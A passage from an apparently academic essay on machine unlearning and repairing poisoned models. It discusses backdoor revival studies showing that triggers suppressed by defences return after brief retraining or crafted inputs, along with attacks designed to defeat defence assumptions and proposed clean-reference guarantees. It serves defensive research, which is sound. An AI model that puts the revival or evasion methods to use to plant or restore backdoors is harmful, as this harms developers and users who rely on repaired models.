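The trace in any one picture is faint. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise, the test would flag about 2.4% of the noisy pictures before unlearning and 1.8% after. The average over 750 pictures is far more revealing. If the model never trained on the noise, that average would have a standard deviation of only about 0.037, so −0.234 is more than six standard deviations below zero. If other runs of the method leave a similar trace, an auditor could tell unlearned models from retrained ones with an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for each kind of model. These error rates imply an ε of about 7 or more, which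 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of over 1,000.

Most of the methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested looked good on the simple loss test, but none fully passed this one. This fits their wider finding that no approximate method removed every kind of poison, even with a complete list of the poisoned data. For privacy deletion, this result is a failure, because the model still depends on details of individual records and someone who knows those details can show it. However, the auditor here knows the exact noise, while an outsider would usually know less about a patient's scan. The result is therefore a better measure of whether the method meets the standard than of the risk to a patient.

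The same trace may not matter at all to a developer repairing a model. The noisy pictures had correct labels and the noise caused no errors, so there is no affected domain and no corrected accuracy to improve. Removing the remaining two thirds of the trace would not correct any wrong answers.

### A trigger that looks removed and returns

Leftover influence is harder to dismiss when the bad data taught the model a backdoor, a hidden link between a trigger and an answer the attacker chose. Researchers have tested whether a repaired model relearns that link more easily than a clean model learns it.

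Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this on image classifiers with four kinds of backdoor. They applied five published defences that use a small set of clean images and no list of the poisoned ones. All five reduced the attack success rate to a low level. The researchers then briefly trained the models on poisoned data again to try to revive the backdoors. With two of the leading defences, attack success returned to about 82% and 85% on average. It stayed low in clean models given the same brief training.

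The attack success rate also stayed low after a repair that used real triggered pictures with their correct labels. In one set of CIFAR-10 models, this repair cut the average rate from 99.1% to 1.3%, and the attempted revival raised it only to 2.2%. Min and colleagues treat the repair as an ideal because a defender normally doesn't have such pictures. But a developer who has found some of the poisoned images and can label them correctly does have them, though perhaps only a few.

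The revival test assumes that the attacker can change the model's weights. Min and colleagues also tested an attacker who can only submit pictures to the model, and attack success on the repaired models rose by 66 percentage points on average. The same attack had little effect on clean models. The attack was weaker when the attacker didn't know which defence the developer had used, with an average success rate of 32%.

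Later work has found the same problem elsewhere. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading defences, and attack success climbed back above 80% in most cases. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) studied models that handle both pictures and text. Models repaired with earlier defences easily regained high attack success, while those given the paper's own repair regained it much more slowly. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examined adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a large model. One pass through a few poisoned examples raised attack success from 0% to 100% in a repaired adapter, but left it at 0% in an adapter that had never had a backdoor.

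*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) compares three defences on a traffic-sign dataset. The researchers' own method kept attack success below 50% in half of the cases. Another defence, SAU, resisted revival better, but its models recognised the attacked pictures about as poorly as the others did. They gave a different wrong answer in place of the attacker's, like the invented model A with its low attack success rate and low corrected accuracy. SAU was also one of the three defences that Zhu and colleagues found vulnerable, so a defence's apparent strength depends on which revival test researchers use.

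One objection is that anyone who can retrain a model can plant a backdoor in it, whether or not it had one before. The adapter study supports this: one adapter that the researchers classed as equal to the untouched model also reached 100% by the third pass. Repaired models differ mainly in how quickly the backdoor takes hold. Speed matters when people download a model, repair it and then train it further on their own data, which is the situation Zhu and colleagues have in mind.

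It could also matter when there is no attacker left. Suppose a developer misses 20 poisoned images when she repairs her model, and later updates the model on the same data. Twenty images might be too few to teach the trigger to a new model but enough to revive it in a repaired one. None of these studies tested that, and none tested Potion or REM. One of the two defences that Min and colleagues singled out disables selected weights, much as Potion does, so there is some reason to worry about Potion.

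### What the two kinds of reference say about revival

The corrective view can account for an attacker who only submits pictures. The affected domain includes triggered pictures that the attacker has altered further to revive the backdoor. If the model fails on them, the developer's test set was too narrow and she overestimated the model's corrected accuracy. But no measure of a finished model's accuracy shows what will happen if someone trains it further.

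Matching the clean reference does cover this. Let T be any later training procedure, including one that an attacker chooses. If the unlearning algorithm U satisfies the (ε, δ) condition with the clean reference in place of the retrain reference, then for every set R of models,

Pr[T(U(A(D), F, D)) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(A(D \ C)) ∈ R] + δ.

This is because the original condition holds for every set of models, including the set that T would turn into backdoored ones. With small ε and δ, a trigger can return in the repaired model only about as often as it would appear in a clean one. Triantafillou and colleagues leave the difference between deleting and suppressing knowledge outside the scope of their paper, but a repair that met their definition in this form would do more than suppress the knowledge.

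Zhu and colleagues also define complete removal by comparison with a clean model, but they require only that the repaired model give the same outputs as the clean model on both clean and poisoned inputs. Two models can agree on all of those inputs and still relearn a trigger at different speeds, so a repaired model could meet this definition and fail the revival test that Zhu and colleagues use to criticise earlier defences.

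### When nobody knows which inputs to test

A developer may be unable to compute corrected accuracy when an attacker hides the target or tries to lower accuracy on everything. Goel and colleagues concede that these two cases are hard.

In a targeted attack such as Witches' Brew, the bad data may change the model's answer on only one picture, chosen by the attacker. Pawelczyk and colleagues could measure whether a repair worked because they had chosen the targets. A developer doesn't know the targets and so can't measure this. The target probably isn't among the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, and even if it were, getting it wrong would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

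The rules for choosing the strength of a repair also fail here, because the poisoned training pictures in Witches' Brew have correct labels. Goel and colleagues' proxy would give the model a better score for getting these pictures wrong, and *Potion*'s stopping rule would keep strengthening the repair until the model no longer recognised most of them. Matching the retrain reference doesn't require knowing the target, so it still works when the list is complete.

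An attack on overall accuracy puts every input in the affected domain, so there are no unaffected inputs on which to measure clean accuracy. The developer can still measure accuracy on trusted test pictures, but she doesn't know what accuracy a clean model would have reached. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues, 750 poisoned pictures lowered accuracy to 81.7%, 1,000 to 77.2%, and 1,250 to 69.6%, while retraining without the poison gave 89.2%. Goel and colleagues' criterion requires nine tenths of the clean model's accuracy, which here is 80.3%, so the model with 750 poisoned pictures would pass without any repair.

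Such attacks can be easier to repair than to recognise. When all the poisoned pictures were known, continuing to train on the others raised the three models' accuracy to 87.7%, 87.6% and 86.7%, using about a tenth of the original training compute. The same method usually failed against targeted attacks, even though the model's ordinary accuracy stayed competitive, so success against one kind of poison is poor evidence that a method will work against another.

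An attacker who knows the repair method can exploit its assumptions. Many defences assume that poisoned pictures form a distinct group inside the network, and Zhu and colleagues cite two attacks that other researchers designed to break this assumption. They also report that existing defences are weakest when learning the trigger and learning the ordinary task change the weights in overlapping ways. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison usually shifts the weights in directions that clean examples don't affect, and found support for this in a simple linear model. If an attacker can make the changes from poisoned and clean examples overlap, the developer has to choose between keeping the trigger and losing accuracy on ordinary pictures.

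Provable guarantees for unlearning do not necessarily prevent attacks. Marchant and colleagues attacked a certified method, and Pawelczyk and colleagues note other attacks that poison models through the deletion system itself, even when the unlearning has provable guarantees.

### Wider tests, clean references and guarantees on accuracy

One response is to test more widely. Pawelczyk and colleagues want researchers to use several kinds of poison alongside existing tests, and Min and colleagues want them to report how easily a backdoor returns. For a known trigger, a developer can get a firm result with a small test. If she adds the trigger to 300 new pictures from other classes and the model puts none of them in class zero, she can be about 95% confident that the attack success rate on such pictures is below 1%. Anyone who has the trigger and the finished model can repeat this check, whereas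 Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can confirm privacy deletion by inspecting the finished model.

The check covers only the trigger she knows about. A revival test would add some information, but to interpret it she needs to know how quickly a clean model would learn the same trigger. Min and colleagues faced a similar problem when designing their attack. Because an attacker may not have a clean model, they used a model repaired with the true trigger instead.

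Another response is to build a clean reference where possible. A developer could take a smaller dataset that she has checked thoroughly, plant some poison in it, train a model, and repair it with only part of the poison identified. She would also train a model on the checked data without the poison, then compare the two models' answers and how readily each learns the trigger afterwards. Pawelczyk and colleagues use nearly the same procedure to evaluate unlearning methods, except that they identify all the poison. From this test she could learn how well her method and settings work on the corruption she planted, but not whether her real model contains something different. She has no clean reference for her real model, and Zhu and colleagues also treat the clean model as unknown when they design their repair.

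A further possibility is the guarantee on accuracy that Goel and colleagues leave as an open question. It might state that, with probability at least 1 − η over the random choice of found records and the randomness of training,

corrected accuracy of U's model ≥ corrected accuracy of A(D \ C) − γ,

where η and γ are small numbers. It would give the developer what she mainly wants, which is right answers on the affected domain, and would let a method improve on the clean model. It would also ignore harmless traces such as the random noise.

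Any proof would need assumptions about what kind of corruption is present and how the developer found her sample. The guarantee would also be an average, so an attack could still succeed if its trigger usually failed but always worked on one important picture. The guarantee would cover only the current model, and further training might make the trigger work again.

A distributional guarantee against the clean reference would cover both the single picture and the later training. But nobody knows how to prove one for a general kind of corruption when some of the bad data is unidentified. Existing proofs for privacy deletion compare the model with a reference that has not trained on the forget set but may have trained on undetected poison.
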